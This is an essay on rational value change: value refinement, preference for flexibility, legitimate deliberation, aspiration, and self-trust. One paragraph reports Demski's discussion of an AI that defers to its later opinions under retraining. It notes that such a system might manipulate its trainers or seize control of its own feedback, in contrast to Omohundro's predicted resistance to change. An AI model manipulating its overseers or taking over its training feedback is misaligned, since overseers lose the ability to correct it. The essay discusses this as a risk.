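London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a counterpart for values within the Jeffrey–Bolker theory. The agent refines an option by distinguishing ways of carrying it out that she had not considered. Suppose the lawyer values teaching at 60 but has never thought about the difference between primary and secondary schools. She expects one to be worth 80 to her and the other 40, but she can't say which. If she chose teaching without thinking about the difference, she would be equally likely to end up in either, so teaching would be worth the average, 60. If she thinks about it first, she can choose the better one and get 80.

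The general theorem assumes that the agent's present valuation of an option equals her expected valuation after refining it, and that she thinks the refined options might differ in value. Refining the option she currently favours then has a positive expected value. If each refinement has the same cost and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue until the next expected gain is less than the cost.

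Refinement can also resolve a conflict between two values without anyone deciding how much each counts. Someone torn between honesty and compassion may notice a way of telling the truth that is both more honest and kinder than any option she had considered. She may not find one, but she has a reason to look as long as she thinks there is some probability of finding one.

The first assumption only has to hold on average, and an agent who fears corruption can satisfy it too. London and Mohseni find a gain because they measure the result by the values the agent will have afterwards, which assumes that she trusts those values. This is reasonable for the changes they have in mind, since they exclude transformations of preference. They consider only cases in which an agent makes commitments she already endorses more precise, which does not describe the lawyer's loss of ambition after her illness.

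### Keeping options open

An agent's attitude to her later values also affects how many options she wants. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), the economist David Kreps studied how someone unsure of her future tastes ranks menus of options.

Kreps used two conditions in addition to a complete and transitive ranking of menus. Adding items never makes a menu worse. And if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first brings none either. An agent who meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

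V(M) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

where each s is a possible future taste, u(x, s) is the value of x by that taste, and the maximum is over the items x in the menu M. The probability of each taste is already included in u.

In the example, the agent who trusts her reflection values the menu of A and B at 6.5, A alone at 5 and B alone at 4, which fits Kreps's model. The agent who fears corruption values the menu at 4.5, less than A alone, and so violates the first condition. She would like someone to remove B before she changes her mind, as Ulysses would like to lose the option to steer towards the Sirens. An agent's attitude to her later values can therefore be inferred from her preferences between menus, but not from her preference between A and B.

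A preference for long menus doesn't show why an agent has it. A diner may want a long menu because she doesn't know what she will fancy tonight, without thinking that tonight's preferences will be any better than this afternoon's. The hedonistic agent also likes long menus. Given a choice between A and B, it would value reflection at 6.5, just as the agent who trusts her reflection would. But if it could take a pill that made it value B at 100, it would prefer the pill to any amount of reflection. The agent who trusts her reflection would still value B at 4 on the supposition that the pill had changed her mind. Trusting some later evaluations is therefore different from judging everything by whatever one will think later.

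### What makes a change trustworthy

In Demski's example of a pill that rewrites beliefs, a thinker has credences P₁, P₂ and P₃ on successive days. If she keeps thinking, she will arrive at P₄, which she trusts in advance. If she takes the pill, she will have credences Q₄ instead and continue from there. Even if Q₄ is exactly what some other perfectly rational person thinks on the fourth day, switching from P₃ to Q₄ can still be irrational, because she had no reason to defer to that person.

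Demski has admitted that this distinction between good reasoning and disruption does not follow from the axioms, which constrain a thinker's attitudes but not the process that produces them. If the pill would also bring B to 8 or 0 with equal probability, an agent who trusted the pill and distrusted reflection would be as coherent as one who did the reverse. Calling reasoning internal and disruption external doesn't help, because, as one of Demski's readers noted, people also form their opinions by talking to others, reading and observing nature. The reader asked what distinguishes the influences that corrupt from those that don't.

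In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski separates the processes an agent happens to endorse from those it ought to endorse, which he calls legitimate. An agent can be wrong about legitimacy, and knows from past mistakes that it may be wrong now. Some failures are easy to recognise. A person should not defer to her self of a year from now about what she had for lunch yesterday, because she will have forgotten. Similarly, the law may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk. Demski also lists dozens of marks of good reasoning, such as being valid, resting on few assumptions, surviving attempts at refutation, and not coming from a wish to reach a particular conclusion. He doubts that any simple theory covers them all, though he is open to one.

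In that essay, Demski aims to describe how people could come to trust an AI system. He imagines one that completely endorses its later opinions while people continue to retrain it. If it expected them to say on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday, it would shut down on Tuesday. This is the opposite of the resistance Omohundro predicts. But such a system might manipulate its trainers into approving of the manipulation, or seize control of the feedback and tell itself that this was right. Demski concludes that it should endorse its later opinions except those that result from illegitimate feedback. He hopes that a system with a roughly correct idea of legitimacy would help people improve it, but concedes that missing a few methods of manipulation could be catastrophic.

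A commenter on the essay objected that people's standards of legitimacy conflict just as their values do. These standards are preferences about how to interpret people and how to settle their inner conflicts. Slightly different standards could lead to end points that are each unacceptable by the standards reached at the other. The commenter suggested using people's existing standards to settle conflicts among those standards, one acceptable step at a time, while recognising that another starting point might have led elsewhere.

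The objection is strong, and it applies within a single person too. Suppose the agent choosing between A and B trusts both a long argument with her critics and a month alone in the mountains. If she knows that the argument would raise B's utility to 8 and the month alone would reduce it to 0, she cannot fully trust both, because B would have to be worth both 8 and 0 to her now. To be coherent, she must trust at least one of them less, but coherence does not determine which one. If she cannot predict either result, she can trust both for now. But if she then tries both and they disagree, her separate trust in each does not settle how much she should value B.

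Demski leans towards a single standard of legitimacy for everyone. If such a standard exists, at least one of the agent's two methods is flawed in a way the agent has yet to discover. If it doesn't, two careful people, or one person on two possible paths, may end up with different values without making a mistake.

### Wanting to have other values

People often have preferences about their own preferences. Jeffrey's *Preference among Preferences* (1974) describes a smoker, Akrates, who prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. Jeffrey's theory can represent this unchanged, because "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition and so can have a desirability. Akrates might give smoking a desirability of 2 and abstaining −2, while giving "I prefer smoking" −3 and "I prefer abstaining" 3. These values are consistent, because the news that he preferred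 abstaining would also be news that he was going to give up cigarettes without a struggle.

Akrates would gladly take a pill that removed his craving, so a change need not come from reasoning to be welcome. But he approves of the change because of values he already has, including his concern for his health. Omohundro could accept this case as one more exception. The case does not show why an agent should welcome a change whose result it can't yet specify.

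The philosopher Agnes Callard discusses changes of that kind in *Aspiration* (2018). One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. Other reasons she may have, such as an easy grade, don't explain why she keeps trying to hear what her teacher hears. The value of the music would explain it, but she can't yet fully appreciate that value. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic, meaning that a person acts on it while grasping it only in part and expecting to grasp it better later.

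Callard is responding to a dilemma she takes from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If the student's new value follows from her old ones, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't, she had no reason to acquire it. Callard answers that the person the student is trying to become sets the standard, and that her early efforts are better or worse attempts to become that person. This answer fits the experience of learning to love something difficult. It also explains why the student can't do the calculation for A and B, since she doesn't know what it would be like to value the music at 8.

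But someone who joins a cult to learn devotion to its leader can describe himself in the same way as the music student. He too only partly grasps what he hopes to value, and his later self will also approve of the change. That approval is therefore not enough to distinguish him from the student. One also has to say that music is worth loving and the leader is not, or that the class improves people's judgement and the cult damages it.

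### Whether the standard can change as well

An agent who distinguishes good revisions from corruption has a standard for doing so, and that standard may be fixed or open to revision. If it is fixed, she seems to have a fixed utility function at a higher level. For example, she might hold that B is worth whatever careful argument would show it to be worth. Her evaluation of B may change as she argues, but her rule for valuing B stays the same. By Omohundro's reasoning, she should then protect that rule as firmly as his agent protects its love of books.

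She can make the rule less rigid by making it more abstract. If the rule is "B is worth whatever good reasoning would conclude", she can change her mind about what good reasoning is and treat this as a change of belief. But two people could accept that rule and agree on nothing else, and it would not help either of them decide whether to trust a month in the mountains. A defender can keep the function fixed this way only by giving it very little content.

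If the standard is open to revision, the agent needs some way to tell good revisions from bad ones. A second standard for judging the first would raise the same question, and so on without end. Levi's theory of choice under conflicting values includes a limited hierarchy of this kind. As London and Mohseni describe it, when an agent's values leave several acts admissible, she applies second-order values to choose among them, then higher-order values if several still remain. This helps with a particular choice, but it doesn't show that the higher-order values are the right ones.

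Demski's approach to belief does not need separate levels for beliefs about beliefs. For example, a forecaster who notices that events she calls 80% likely happen 90% of the time can raise her future estimates without first assigning probabilities to her probabilities, and then probabilities to those. A logical inductor's self-trust also extends to its later prices, which serve as its probabilities, without such a hierarchy. Its algorithm is fixed, but that algorithm is not a utility function because it forms opinions and does not rank outcomes.

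Someone can examine her values in a similar way. If she keeps regretting decisions she made when tired, she can give less weight to what she wants when she is tired. Unlike the forecaster, who checks her estimates against events, she is checking some of her evaluations against others. If a bad influence produced her regrets, she may correct her judgement in the wrong direction.

This makes her revisions fallible but not impossible. At any moment she needs only some view about which next steps to trust, and she can form it without completing the whole hierarchy. She can question one part of her outlook while relying on the rest, and question the rest later.

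She gives up a guarantee about where the process will end. If she trusts the evaluations she will make next year on every subject, and expects that next year she will trust those of the year after in the same way, she has to trust the later ones now, because next year's evaluations include that trust. But most people's trust is more selective. She may trust the judgements she will make next year about A and B, but not those about whom to trust. A series of changes, each acceptable to the person about to undergo it, could then lead to values that she would reject today. The young Russian nobleman might lose his ideals this way without ever taking a step that seemed wrong to him at the time.
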